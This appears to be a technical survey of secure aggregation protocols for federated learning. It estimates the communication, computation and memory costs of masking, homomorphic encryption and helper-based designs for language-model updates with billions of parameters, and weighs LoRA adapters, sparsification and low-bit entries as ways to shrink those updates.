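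Bell-Clark and colleagues propose differential privacy as a safeguard. The verification tree guarantees that no client counts more than once, which limits how much noise differential privacy needs. But noise only limits what the server learns, and it makes the sum less accurate.

*TACITA* (Madathil, Lazzaretti and colleagues, 2025) argues that Willow and OPA offer differential privacy at best. This is fair to Willow, but not to OPA with signatures, which assumes a registry of client keys just as TACITA does. In TACITA, each client signs its encrypted input, and the server can combine the signatures of many clients into one short signature on the sum. The helpers can then check that the sum contains only inputs that registered clients signed. Each client still sends one message, and its size does not depend on the number of clients.

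TACITA also avoids a joint key set-up for each aggregation by adapting an encryption scheme in which every helper creates its key independently. Madathil and colleagues released an open-source proof-of-concept implementation. Their design suits an operator that can already identify its clients, such as a group of hospitals. For an app with millions of users, someone the server cannot influence has to provide the registry, because a server that could register invented clients could still carry out the attack.

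### Checking the result

The protections so far keep updates private, but a malicious server could still send clients a false result. Clients can detect this if each attaches a checksum to its update, chosen so that the sum of the checksums equals the checksum of the summed updates. Suppose the clients share the weights 3 and 4, which the server does not know. Client A has the entries 5 and 2 and adds the checksum 3·5 + 4·2 = 23. Client B has 7 and 4 and adds 37. The entries sum to 12 and 6, and the checksums sum to 60, which equals 3·12 + 4·6. If the server changed the 12 to 13, the correct checksum would be 63, which does not match 60.

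*SealAgg* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses two hidden checksums of this kind and a value that ties them to the current aggregation. Clients encrypt these together with the update and can then disconnect, because three servers carry out the check. The checksums are short, but a client has to process every entry of the update to compute them. Gao and colleagues report that checking accounts for only a small part of the total overhead, though the design depends on additional servers.

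*FOVA* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) makes the sum verifiable and also hides it from the server. Hiding the sum matters because a malicious server may be able to reconstruct training data even from a sum. FOVA uses a verifiable form of Paillier encryption, and each client sends one message per iteration. As in other designs that hide the sum, someone other than the server has to hold the decryption key. The full guarantee applies only if every client takes part. When some are missing, nobody can tell whether they dropped out or the server discarded their updates.

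In tests on an industrial federated-learning framework, FOVA was up to three orders of magnitude faster than the most relevant earlier protocols. The tests compared protocols with related goals, so they do not show that FOVA is as fast as masking. Clients still have to encrypt the whole update, which takes more computation as L grows.

### Proofs about the update itself

None of these measures prevents a malicious client from submitting absurd values, since Willow's proof covers only the key. ACORN and RoFL add proofs that every entry in the update stays within agreed limits. On a laptop, an ACORN client can prove in under 80 seconds that each of 250,000 entries is below 2^16 in size. If the time grows in proportion to the number of entries, 2^20 entries would take more than five minutes, compared with 1.8 seconds for Willow's key proof. ACORN's proof adds only about 10% to communication.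 According to Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, ACORN needs at least six rounds to remove the offending clients and still obtain a sum, and they cite a newer protocol that needs three. They also describe such proofs for OPA but did not implement them, so OPA's timings include no protection against malformed inputs. Bell-Clark and colleagues expect ACORN's proofs to work with Willow, because the two protocols use the same type of mask.

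### Costs at the same level of security

The next table shows what each design adds to withstand a malicious server that colludes with some of the other parties. It excludes proofs about the update itself. The byte counts, except WillowFold's, assume 64-byte signatures and about 1,000 clients. Willow's clients need their proofs even with a semi-honest server if some clients may be malicious.

| Design | Added rounds | Added bytes | Added computation | Growth with L | Stops invented clients |
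|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise masks between all clients | 1, for all clients | 131 KB download per client | About 2,000 signature checks per client | None | Yes, with a registry |
| Flamingo | 1, for helpers | About 4 KB of signatures per helper | About 60 signature checks per helper | None | Yes, with a registry |
| OPA with client signatures | 0 | About 4 KB per client; 16 KB upload per helper | One more mask per client, which the server must also expand | Computation only | Yes, with a registry |
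| Willow | 2, for helpers and verifiers | Under 2 KB per client; 1.5 MB tree | 1.8 s per client; 0.4 s per client for the server and again for verifiers | None | No, noise limits the leak |
| WillowFold, 8 million clients | As Willow | Proof under 60 KB for the committee | Under 1 s for the committee, plus the server's work on the proof | None | As Willow |
| TACITA | 0 for clients | One signature per client, of constant size | Signing, and combining signatures on the server | None in signature size | Yes, with a registry |

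## How each design's costs grow at billions of parameters

In most designs, protecting the sum against a dishonest server takes about as much communication and computation for long updates as for short ones, but this isn't true of the basic protocols. When clients fine-tune every parameter of a language model, the update length L is the number of parameters, and each client has to protect every entry.

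At 16 bits per entry, an unprotected update takes 2 GB for a model with a billion parameters and 140 GB for one with 70 billion. *A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports that several Llama models have 10 to 118 times as many parameters as the older language model BERT. It also cites a 2023 Cisco report that about 30% of edge devices still use connections slower than 10 Mb/s. At 10 Mb/s, uploading 2 GB takes 27 minutes and uploading 140 GB takes 31 hours. Each extra byte per entry adds 1 GB to the smaller update and 70 GB to the larger one.

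### A billion entries with pairwise masks

Suppose 1,024 clients each have an update with a billion 16-bit entries. A masked entry takes 26 bits, so each client uploads 3.25 GB instead of 2 GB. By Bonawitz and colleagues' formula, each client also sends and receives a total of about 0.23 MB of keys and shares, less than 0.01% of the upload. Relative to the size of the update, secure aggregation therefore adds no more communication than it does at a million entries.

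Computation is the difficulty. If every pair of clients shares a mask, each client must expand 1,024 seeds into a billion entries each. To protect a 2 GB update, it therefore generates about 10^12 mask entries, or 3.3 TB of pseudorandom output. If each client shares masks with only 100 neighbours, this falls to about 10^11 entries, or 328 GB.

In the 2017 prototype, a client generated about 74 million mask entries per second when there were 1,000 participants and each vector had 100,000 entries. At that speed, the billion-entry update would take a client 3.9 hours, or 23 minutes with 100 neighbours. This may be acceptable for an institution that has just trained the model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A client that trains on 100,000 tokens therefore performs about 600,000 operations per parameter, but generates only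 101 mask entries per parameter if it has 100 neighbours.

The server's computation is a bigger problem. With 1,000 clients and 10% dropouts, the prototype server took 180.9 seconds for 100,000 entries. If that time scales linearly, a billion entries would take 1.8 million seconds, or about 21 days on one thread. It would take 14 hours with no dropouts and 48 days with 30% dropouts. Linear scaling is a reasonable assumption because the server spent nearly all of its time expanding seeds, but it ignores any slowdown from running out of memory.

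An operator could cut the 21 days to minutes. The next table assumes 1,000 clients and 10% dropouts. Its last two rows also assume a generator that produces 2 GB per second on each thread, which is realistic for processors with built-in AES instructions. The prototype's server produced about 0.15 GB per second, and Bonawitz and colleagues expected a large gain from a better generator.

| Server set-up | Seeds to expand | Time for a billion entries |
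|---|---|---|
| 2017 prototype, masks between all clients | 90,900 | 21 days |
| 2017 prototype, 100 neighbours | 9,900 | 2.3 days |
| 100 neighbours, faster generator | 9,900 | 4.5 hours |
| The same on 64 threads | 9,900 | 4 minutes |

The last row assumes that the work divides perfectly among the threads.

ACORN's method of adding up short keys before expanding them helps even more. Unmasking for 10,000 clients on one laptop thread would take 2.7 hours with this method and 18 days without it, if the times measured at 2^20 entries are scaled linearly to a billion.

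### From a million to 70 billion entries

The next table compares the designs for three update lengths. All of its figures are calculations from published formulas and parameters, not measurements. They rest on these assumptions:

- Every entry has 16 bits, and 10% of clients drop out in the pairwise designs.
- Homomorphic encryption uses CKKS with the parameters that Jin and colleagues chose, which give 66 bytes per entry. If helpers share the key, each receives and returns one polynomial per ciphertext.
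- OPA uses the parameters from its benchmarks, with 2,048 numbers in each key and 53 bits per masked entry.
- Willow uses the parameters that Bell-Clark and colleagues list for 1,000 clients and ten million entries. For 100 clients, the calculation leaves the same room for errors but uses three fewer bits per sum.
- Shared updates use 16-byte numbers. With 1,000 clients, there are 220 helpers and 100 entries per polynomial, as in one of the examples that Mehmood and colleagues measured. With 100 clients, there are 20 helpers and 10 entries per polynomial.

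The computation columns count mask entries for pairwise masks and Willow, multiplications for OPA and shared updates, and ciphertexts for CKKS. They leave out adding up the uploads, which every design requires. Where a cell has two values, the first is for 100 clients and the second for 1,000.

| Design | Entries | Client upload | Client computation | Server computation | Load per helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
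| Pairwise, all clients | 10^6 | 2.9 / 3.3 MB | 10^8 / 10^9 | 10^9 / 9×10^10 | No helpers |
| Pairwise, all clients | 10^9 | 2.9 / 3.3 GB | 10^11 / 10^12 | 10^12 / 9×10^13 | No helpers |
| Pairwise, all clients | 7×10^10 | 201 / 228 GB | 7×10^12 / 7×10^13 | 7×10^13 / 6×10^15 | No helpers |
| Pairwise, 100 neighbours | 10^6 | 2.9 / 3.3 MB | 10^8 | 10^9 / 10^10 | No helpers |
| Pairwise, 100 neighbours | 10^9 | 2.9 / 3.3 GB | 10^11 | 10^12 / 10^13 | No helpers |
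| Pairwise, 100 neighbours | 7×10^10 | 201 / 228 GB | 7×10^12 | 7×10^13 / 7×10^14 | No helpers |
| CKKS | 10^6 | 66 MB | 245 | Additions only | 33 MB each way |
| CKKS | 10^9 | 66 GB | 244,000 | Additions only | 33 GB each way |
| CKKS | 7×10^10 | 4.7 TB | 17 million | Additions only | 2.3 TB each way |
| OPA, table-based masks | 10^6 | 6.7 MB | 2×10^9 | 2×10^9 | 0.1–0.2 / 1–2 MB |
| OPA, table-based masks | 10^9 | 6.6 GB | 2×10^12 | 2×10^12 | 0.1–0.2 / 1–2 MB |
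| OPA, table-based masks | 7×10^10 | 464 GB | 10^14 | 10^14 | 0.1–0.2 / 1–2 MB |
| Willow, polynomial masks | 10^6 | 3.2 / 3.6 MB | 10^6 | 10^6 | 0.12 MB |
| Willow, polynomial masks | 10^9 | 3.0 / 3.4 GB | 10^9 | 10^9 | 0.12 MB |
| Willow, polynomial masks | 7×10^10 | 208 / 235 GB | 7×10^10 | 7×10^10 | 0.12 MB |
| Shared updates | 10^6 | 32 / 35 MB | 4×10^7 / 5×10^8 | 4×10^7 / 5×10^8 | 160 MB |
| Shared updates | 10^9 | 32 / 35 GB | 4×10^10 / 5×10^11 | 4×10^10 / 5×10^11 | 160 GB |
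| Shared updates | 7×10^10 | 2.2 / 2.5 TB | 3×10^12 / 3×10^13 | 3×10^12 / 3×10^13 | 11 TB |

Willow scales best in theory because each client generates only one mask, uploads little more than with pairwise masks, and relies on helpers whose load does not grow with the update. Generating a mask entry takes roughly 26 nanoseconds in Willow's longest benchmark, similar to the 14 to 20 nanoseconds in the 2017 pairwise prototype.

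At Willow's measured speed, a client would mask a billion entries in 26 seconds and 70 billion in half an hour. The server took 3.3 milliseconds to add each client's contribution of ten million entries, so adding 1,000 contributions of a billion entries would take about 5.6 minutes on one thread. Checking the clients' proofs would take 6.8 minutes regardless of update length, so the server would spend more time adding updates than checking proofs only above about 1.2 billion entries.

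### Full encryption

Full encryption of a billion entries produces a 66 GB upload. Sending it would take 71 minutes at 15.6 MB/s, the speed that Jin and colleagues used for traffic between distant data centres. A masked update from one of 1,000 clients would take 3.5 minutes. For 70 billion entries, the fully encrypted upload would take 3.5 days and the masked one 4 hours.

Jin and colleagues' test with Llama 2, which has 6.74 billion parameters, allows a partial check of these figures. They report an encrypted size of 417 GB, apparently in binary units, which is 448 billion bytes, or 66 bytes per entry. Their smaller models have the same ratio, so the encrypted size grew in proportion to L.

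Aggregation time grew faster than the number of parameters. Aggregating three encrypted models took 13,067 seconds (3.6 hours), compared with 40 minutes for unencrypted ones. Encrypted aggregation took about 1.5 times as long per entry as it did for a Vision Transformer with 86 million parameters. Unencrypted aggregation also slowed down per entry, by a factor of about 1.75, so the cause may be memory or storage rather than encryption. Whatever the cause, linear extrapolations from short updates could be too optimistic.

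Other parameters would make the encrypted update much smaller. The protocol by Morona-Mínguez and colleagues needs about 4.4 bytes per entry with 64 clients, or 4.4 GB for a billion entries, plus a decryption share of the same size. For a few dozen institutions that all stay online, encryption could therefore require sending no more than about three times as much data as masking, even for very large models.

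### Table-based masks

OPA's helpers do little work at any vector length, but masking long vectors is slow for its clients. At a billion multiplications per second, a client would take 34 minutes to mask a billion entries. The implementation that Mehmood and colleagues tested was much slower, taking 27.8 seconds for 100,000 entries, which extrapolates to more than three days for a billion.

The public table would take 33 TB for a billion entries and 2.3 PB for 70 billion. For a billion entries, a client would have to generate all 33 TB from a seed, ten times the pseudorandom output it needs for pairwise masks with all 1,023 other clients. Replacing the table with polynomials, as Willow does, is therefore essential at this scale.

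OPA's protection against a malicious server also adds to the server's work. With 1,000 clients and a billion entries, the server would have to expand another 6.6 TB of masks, which would take just under an hour on one thread with the 2 GB per second generator.

LERNA's committee would have even more trouble, because each of its 16,384 helpers sends a full-length mask. At the 145 bits per entry in LERNA's benchmark, each helper would send 18 GB for a billion entries, for a total of almost 300 TB.

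### Shared updates

Sharing the update itself makes the helpers' downloads grow with both n and L. With 1,000 clients, a billion entries and 100 entries per polynomial, each client sends each helper ten million numbers. At 16 bytes per number, each helper receives

1,000 · 10^9 / 100 · 16 bytes = 160 GB.

Downloading 160 GB would take 2.2 hours at 20 MB/s, the 5G download speed that Mehmood and colleagues assume, and about two minutes on a 10 Gb/s data-centre connection. The table shows the same figure for 100 clients only because the smaller committee packs a tenth as many entries into each polynomial.

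The server also relays these shares. With 220 helpers, it receives 35 TB and sends 35 TB, which together take 47 minutes at the 25 GB/s that Mehmood and colleagues assume for the server. Using 26-bit numbers instead of 128-bit ones would cut each helper's download to 32.5 GB and each client's upload from 35 GB to 7 GB, which is still more than twice what a pairwise-mask client uploads.

In a two-server design with 1,000 clients and a billion entries per vector, the server that receives seeds instead of full-length shares would expand them into 10^12 numbers, or 3.3 TB. This would take 27 minutes on one thread with the faster generator, and client dropouts would not increase the time.

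### Memory and sending updates in chunks

Large updates can exhaust a computer's memory before the cryptography becomes a problem. *AEGIS* (2026) puts the memory for fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter Llama model at about 26 GB for the weights and another 26 GB for the gradients, plus the optimiser's data. A masked copy of the update, stored as 32-bit integers, would take another 52 GB.

Bonawitz and colleagues note that a client can mask its vector without making a copy. This works only if the space allocated to each entry is large enough to hold the masked value. A 26-bit masked entry does not fit into the 16 bits that held the gradient, so a client with little memory has to mask and upload the update in pieces.

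In *Empowering Federated Learning for Massive Models with NVIDIA FLARE*, Roth, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured unprotected transfers using FLARE, NVIDIA's open-source framework for federated learning. They sent a 128 GB model between a server and two clients, splitting it into 1 MB chunks because common messaging software limits each message to 2 GB. But the recipient still reassembled the whole model in memory. Each client used about 256 GB of memory, and the server used over 512 GB, with peaks of 700 GB or more. Receiving and returning the model took about 100 minutes at the site with the faster connection.

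In *Optimizing Federated Learning in the Era of LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reduced memory use by preparing the model in parts rather than all at once. They sent a Llama model with about a billion parameters (5.7 GB at 32 bits per parameter) from a server to one client.

| Method | Peak memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model at once | 42.4 GB | 47 s |
| One layer at a time | 23.3 GB | 50 s |
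| From a file, in small chunks | 19.2 GB | 170 s |

Sending one layer at a time almost halved memory use and hardly slowed the transfer. Sending smaller chunks took over three times as long and saved little more memory, because the largest layers take up about 1 GB each.

The same approach works for masking, because each mask entry affects only one entry of the update. A client can generate one chunk of each of its masks, add these chunks to the matching chunk of the update, send the result and reuse the memory. The server needs to store only a running sum, which takes 4 GB for a billion 32-bit integers. Helpers that receive shared updates can also keep a running sum, so a helper in the example above downloads 160 GB but needs only 160 MB to store its total. LightSecAgg's clients can't do this, because they have to keep every client's mask shares until they know who has dropped out.

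Chunks create a new problem when a client drops out partway through its upload. If client C disconnects after sending the first half of its masked update, the server might count C as a survivor for the first half and a dropout for the second. It would then need C's self-mask seed for the first half and C's masking key for the second, and with both secrets it could read the half that C sent. The server therefore has to treat C the same way for the whole update, and should not add any chunk to the running sum until the upload is complete. If all 1,024 clients upload at once, the server may need 3.3 TB of disk space to hold the unfinished updates.

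Alternatively, clients could use fresh keys for each part and treat the parts as separate aggregations. With a thousand parts of a million entries each, keys and shares would grow from 0.23 MB to 229 MB per client, which is 7% of the masked upload. If each client had 100 neighbours, they would take about 22 MB. Some clients would contribute to only some parts, so the server would have to divide each part by the number of clients that contributed to it.

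### From floating-point numbers to integers

To convert a floating-point entry to an integer, the client first clips it, replacing any value outside an agreed range with the nearest limit. It then divides the range into equal steps and rounds the value to the nearest step.

With 16 bits and a range from −2 to 2, each step is 4/65,536, or about 0.00006. Floating-point numbers can represent much smaller values because their steps shrink near zero. If every client has an entry of 0.00002, all of them round it to zero and the sum loses the change. Random rounding avoids this by having each client round the entry up to 0.00006 with a probability of one third and down to zero otherwise, so the average over many clients is close to 0.00002.

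A narrower range makes the steps smaller but clips more values. Mehmood and colleagues clipped all parameters to between −2 and 2 in tests of several models. The conversion had a negligible effect on accuracy except for TinyNet, a small image model, which lost about 4% on the CIFAR-100 image collection. They attribute the loss mainly to clipping, and rounding can hardly have caused it because they used 53-bit numbers. For large models, clients could agree on a separate range for each layer, which would add almost nothing to the upload.

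Higher precision adds gigabytes to the upload at this length. With 1,024 clients, 32-bit entries take 42 bits when masked, so a billion of them require 5.25 GB, compared with 3.25 GB for 16-bit entries. A compromise is to use 22-bit entries, whose sum over 1,024 clients just fits into 32 bits. The upload is then 4 GB, and computers can process 32-bit numbers without unpacking them first.

Formats that save space in ordinary federated learning may not work with masks. In the system that Xu and colleagues describe, clients can convert updates to 8 or 4 bits and send extra data that the server uses to restore the original scale. The server converts each update back to full precision before averaging, which it can't do if the update is masked. Adding the 8-bit or 4-bit numbers directly would work only if all clients used the same scale, because otherwise a 3 could mean 0.03 for one client and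 0.3 for another. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion could affect secure aggregation but did not test this.

### Where the benchmarks stop

Published timings mostly end between 10^5 and 10^7 entries. Bonawitz and colleagues' detailed timings use 100,000 entries, and Mehmood and colleagues compare DisAgg with OPA on updates of up to 297,000. ACORN's measurements reach about a million entries and Willow's ten million. Estimating costs at a billion entries therefore means extrapolating even Willow's figures by a factor of 100, and at 70 billion by a factor of 7,000.

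Newer work still tests models far smaller than billions of parameters. *SecFD-FL* (2026), which forecasts demand at charging stations for electric vehicles, tested pairwise masks with five clients and a model of 46,860 parameters. Each client took 10.4 milliseconds to generate its masks, less than 0.1% of the training time.

Researchers working on secure fine-tuning of language models usually train small adapters to avoid full updates. *FedShield-LLM* (2025) aggregates only adapter updates and cites the communication cost of full ones as a reason. *SHE-LoRA* (2025) includes OpenLLaMA-3B, which has about three billion parameters, but even the paper's "full" encryption baseline encrypts only the adapter. The DistilBERT test by Mehmood and colleagues also used an adapter, which is why its updates were so short.

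Software support for secure aggregation of larger models has come sooner than measurements of its costs. *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* (2024) describes Photon, a system for training whole language models across institutions, and lists secure aggregation among the options its communication layer supports. The Llama 2 test by Jin and colleagues (2023) appears to be the only published measurement of secure aggregation on a full language-model update with billions of entries. It used homomorphic encryption and three clients, so it provides no evidence about dropouts, helper committees or masks at that scale.

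A lack of computing power probably hasn't prevented such tests with small groups. At the speed reported in *SecFD-FL*, each of five clients could generate masks for a billion entries in less than four minutes.

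## Whether smaller updates remove the problem

Many clients may never need to aggregate billions of entries, because they can compress their updates or train a small add-on while leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. The survey by Wu and colleagues describes several kinds of add-on, the smallest of which is a prompt, a set of extra input vectors. Twenty such vectors in a model of width 4,096 have 81,920 entries. Most experiments with secure fine-tuning instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains more parameters than a prompt but still less than 1% of a typical model.

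### What an adapter saves

LoRA freezes a weight matrix and trains a change that is added to it. For a d_out × d_in matrix, the change is a product BA, where B is d_out × r, A is r × d_in, and r is called the rank. The client trains and uploads only B and A, so the number of uploaded entries falls from d_out · d_in to r(d_out + d_in).

*FLoRIST* (2025) gives the example of an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, which has 67,108,864 entries. At rank 16, the two factors together have 262,144 entries, 256 times fewer.

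*Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues, 2025) combined LoRA with secure aggregation. Three clients fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.2 3B on medical questions. Each client trained 24,772,608 parameters, or 0.77% of the model's total of about 3.2 billion. The clients aggregated their LoRA adapters with Lattigo, an open-source library for multiparty homomorphic encryption, which lets them hold the decryption key jointly.

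| Entries per client | Time to aggregate three vectors | Time per million entries |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.059 s | 0.59 s |
| 1 million | 0.47 s | 0.47 s |
| 10 million | 4.37 s | 0.44 s |
| 24.8 million (the adapter) | 11.33 s | 0.46 s |
| 100 million | 68.24 s | 0.68 s |

The three clients together used about one GPU-hour of training per iteration. Even if they trained in parallel and split that hour evenly, 11.33 seconds of aggregation would add only about 1%. Aggregating all 3.2 billion parameters would take at least 37 minutes at the speed in the last row, where the time per entry was already rising.

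The 11.33 seconds cover encryption, addition and joint decryption, but not sending the ciphertexts, which could take longer. At 66 bytes per entry, as in FedML-HE, an encrypted adapter would be 1.6 GB, which is 33 times its plain size at 16 bits per entry but a quarter of the 6.4 GB for an unprotected full update. With pairwise masks and 1,024 clients, the adapter would be about 81 MB.

The savings are just as large for bigger models. Rank-16 adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model have about 207 million entries. A masked upload of the adapters would be 673 MB, compared with 228 GB for the full model.

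Adapters also reduce how often a trained model repeats its training data, a leak that secure aggregation cannot prevent. Bossy and colleagues added real medical records to the training data and then prompted the model with the beginnings of passages from those records. After LoRA fine-tuning, the model reproduced up to ten times fewer of these passages than after full fine-tuning, and its accuracy on medical tests was similar.

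### Payloads that leave out the encryption

Two other systems report small payloads for encrypted adapters, but their figures appear to describe the updates before encryption.

*FedShield-LLM* fine-tunes Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters across three clients. In one of its examples, LoRA reduces the upload from 1,200 MB to 120 MB, which is the size of the 30 million 32-bit parameters in its other example. Encrypting those parameters takes about 15 seconds per client, and decrypting the sum takes less than a second.

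The system uses CKKS with a ring dimension of 16,384, so each ciphertext holds 8,192 entries. An update of 30 million entries needs 3,663 ciphertexts. The modulus has 240 bits, and the encryption library reserves 60 of them for keys, leaving 180. Each ciphertext therefore takes 2 · 16,384 · 180 / 8 bytes, or 737 KB, and the whole upload takes 2.7 GB, more than twice the 1,200 MB that LoRA was meant to avoid. *FedShield-LLM* acknowledges that encryption enlarges the upload and describes this as acceptable for institutions with fast connections.

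Clients also prune their adapters by setting the smallest entries to zero, starting with 20% and reaching 50% by iteration 200. This does not shrink the encrypted upload, because the zeros must stay in place for the clients' entries to line up. Pruning is also no substitute for encryption. The DAGER attack, which reconstructs text from unencrypted updates, had an average ROUGE score of 0.53 without pruning, 0.56 with half the entries pruned, and still 0.42 with 70% pruned.

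In *SafeLM*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) go further and reduce each adapter entry to one bit, +1 or −1, which cuts a client's upload from 450 MB to 14 MB. Each client then encrypts every entry separately with Paillier, which they report makes an iteration take 18.6 times as long. However, they measured this slowdown with only 35 parameters, on one processor thread. A 450 MB update has about 112 million parameters, which would take a client 31 hours to encrypt even at a thousand encryptions per second.

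*SafeLM* also lists the same 14 MB upload with and without encryption. With its 2,048-bit key, each encrypted entry takes 512 bytes, so the encrypted upload would be about 58 GB. Packing many entries into each ciphertext would reduce this to about 170 MB for 50 clients, but the paper does not use packing.

| | *FedShield-LLM* | *SafeLM* |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 3 | 50 |
| Reported upload | 120 MB | 14 MB |
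| Upload with encryption, calculated | 2.7 GB | 58 GB |
| Upload with pairwise masks, calculated without keys and shares | 128 MB | 84 MB |

A more basic flaw in SafeLM is that the server creates the Paillier keys and keeps the secret one, so it can decrypt any client's update. One-bit updates could still work with real secure aggregation, because the server only needs the sum of the clients' values for each entry. SafeLM's server takes their median, which is the majority sign and can be determined from the sum.

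The evidence that one bit is enough is also weak. Accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 98.0%, but the test used records of network traffic, so the result gives little indication of how well the method would work for language tasks.

### Averaging the factors is not averaging the product

A second objection to adapters is that averaging their factors separately can give an inaccurate result. Suppose client A has the factors 1 and 2, and client B has 3 and 4. Their products are 2 and 12, which average 7. But if the server averages the factors separately, it gets 2 and 3, whose product is 6.

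With matrices, the same thing happens because the product of the averages mixes one client's B with another client's A. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) expands this product, which has n² terms for n clients. Only n of them are products that a client trained.

Ma, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CFLoRA*, start from factors that all clients share at the beginning of an iteration. If client i changes them by ΔB_i and ΔA_i, the error is

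average(ΔB_i · ΔA_i) − average(ΔB_i) · average(ΔA_i).

The error is zero if all clients make the same changes. It tends to grow when clients train for more steps or have very different data.

Secure aggregation makes this harder to fix, because the server has only the sums and so cannot multiply each client's factors together. The following table compares the proposed fixes, using the 8,192-by-8,192 matrix at rank 16.

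| Method | Entries each client uploads | Exact average | Works if the server sees only sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average both factors | 262,144 | No | Yes |
| Train only B (FFA-LoRA) | 131,072 | Yes | Yes |
| Alternate between A and B (RoLoRA) | 131,072 | Yes | Yes |
| Train part of A and part of B (CFLoRA) | 131,072 | Yes | Yes |
| Stack all clients' factors (FLoRA) | 262,144 | Yes | No |
| Average the products | 67,108,864 | Yes | Yes |

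Stacking places the clients' factors side by side, so the server would see each client's contribution. Stacking also makes downloads larger, and with 256 clients the stacked factors have as many entries as the full matrix.

If the server may see only sums, averaging the products loses LoRA's savings, because each client has to upload a full-size matrix. *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) uses the average product to calculate the error and adds the correction to the frozen weights. In *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026), the server splits the average product into new factors of rank r. The split is approximate because the average of n products can have rank up to n·r.

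Another approach, described in *FedPA-LoRA* (2026), is to rotate each client's factors so they line up better before averaging. This keeps the upload small but does not generally remove the error.

The exact methods that work with sums halve the upload by training only half of the adapter at a time. *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA* (2025) introduces RoLoRA, in which clients train one factor in one iteration and the other in the next. In CFLoRA, all clients receive the same random choice, for each of the r columns of B, of whether to train that column or the matching row of A. All clients therefore upload entries for the same parameters, as masking requires.

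Ma, Fang and colleagues compared these methods on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, using 25 clients, 10 of which took part in each iteration. When all adapters had the same rank, averaging both factors gave a mean accuracy of 76.7%, compared with 75.5% for alternating, 76.0% for stacking and 79.7% for CFLoRA. Alternating and stacking, which are meant to avoid the aggregation error, therefore lowered accuracy more here than the error itself did.

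When clients used different ranks, simple averaging fell to 67.2%, while CFLoRA reached 79.6%. But with masking, a client with a smaller adapter would have to send masked zeros for the missing columns and rows, so it would save computation but not reduce its upload size.

### Choosing which entries to send

Clients can also shorten an update by sending only some of its entries. *Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (2024) describes the two usual methods, picking entries at random and picking the largest ones.

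Sending only the largest entries of an update works badly with masks. Suppose clients A and B share a mask for every entry, and A sends only entry 3 while B sends only entry 8. A's mask on entry 3 does not cancel, because B never sent the matching value. The clients also have to tell the server which entries they chose, which can reveal private information. For example, in the layer that converts words to vectors, the entries that change most belong to words in the client's text.

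Clients can hide which entries they kept by sending a masked value for every entry, including the zeros, but then the upload is as long as the full update. If all clients use a shared random seed to choose the same entries, they can mask those entries normally as a short update. The next table shows the difference for 1,024 clients that each keep 1% of 2^20 entries, at 16 bits per entry.

| What a client sends | Size, without keys and shares |
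|---|---|
| Full update, unprotected | 2.10 MB |
| Largest 1% with their positions, unprotected | 47 KB |
| Largest 1%, masked so that the positions stay hidden | 3.41 MB |
| Shared random 1%, masked | 34 KB |

With 100 neighbours, keys and shares would add about 22 KB, so they are no longer negligible after this much compression.

In *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021), each pair of clients chooses random positions from a shared seed, so their masks cancel even though different pairs choose different positions. This can weaken privacy if the selection is very sparse. If 1,000 clients each send 1% of their entries and the pairs choose independently, a client shares the mask on nearly every entry it sends with only one other client. The server could then learn the sum of two clients' values for that entry instead of a sum over a large group. Having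 all clients send the same positions avoids this.

A random selection misses many of the most important entries. In *Secure Aggregation with Top-K Sparsification in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Tang, Zhu and Tang (2026) trained ResNet-20, a small image model, with 10 clients that each sent 1% of their entries. Sending the largest entries gave nearly the same accuracy as sending full updates, and much better accuracy than sending a random selection. This held when up to half the clients dropped out.

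The protocol hides the positions by having each client secretly shuffle its entries. The client uploads the shuffled positions and masked values, and the other clients hold secret shares that let them undo the shuffle in the sum. The first message is then only slightly more than 1% of the size of the update.

The rest of the protocol requires much more communication. As in Zhao and Sun's protocol, the second message contains L/(U − T) numbers. In the experiment, at least five clients had to respond (U = 5) and up to three could collude (T = 3), so the second message was half as long as a full update.

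Preparation requires far more communication, because each client shares its shuffle as an L × L table, along with a second table of the same size. It therefore sends every other client 2L²/(U − T) numbers. For ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 parameters, that would be 73 billion numbers per recipient when U − T = 2, or almost 300 GB at 32 bits each. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the burden of preparation grows with the length of the update and suggest short seeds as a possible solution.

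### Low-bit entries still need room for the sum

Clients can instead keep every entry but use fewer bits for each. This works with masking if all clients use the same scale, but it saves less than it would without masking, because each entry still needs extra bits to keep the sum from overflowing. With 1,024 clients, a one-bit entry needs 11 bits when masked and a four-bit entry needs 14.

| Bits per plain entry | Bits per masked entry | Plain upload, a billion entries | Masked upload | Expansion factor |
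|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.13 GB | 1.38 GB | 11 |
| 4 | 14 | 0.50 GB | 1.75 GB | 3.5 |
| 16 | 26 | 2.00 GB | 3.25 GB | 1.63 |
| 32 | 42 | 4.00 GB | 5.25 GB | 1.31 |

Reducing each entry from 32 bits to one makes the plain upload 32 times smaller but the masked upload only 3.8 times smaller. Summing the clients' updates in groups of 32 would reduce a masked one-bit entry to 6 bits, but the server would then see a separate sum for each group.

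Using fewer bits per entry also leaves L, the number of entries, unchanged. A client with a billion one-bit entries must still generate a billion entries for every mask, although each entry is shorter.

### Which training tasks keep L large

Adapters are enough for many fine-tuning tasks, such as training an existing model to answer medical questions. Bossy and colleagues cite research showing that LoRA can match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. For these tasks, secure aggregation handles millions of entries rather than billions, which is close to the range that published benchmarks cover.

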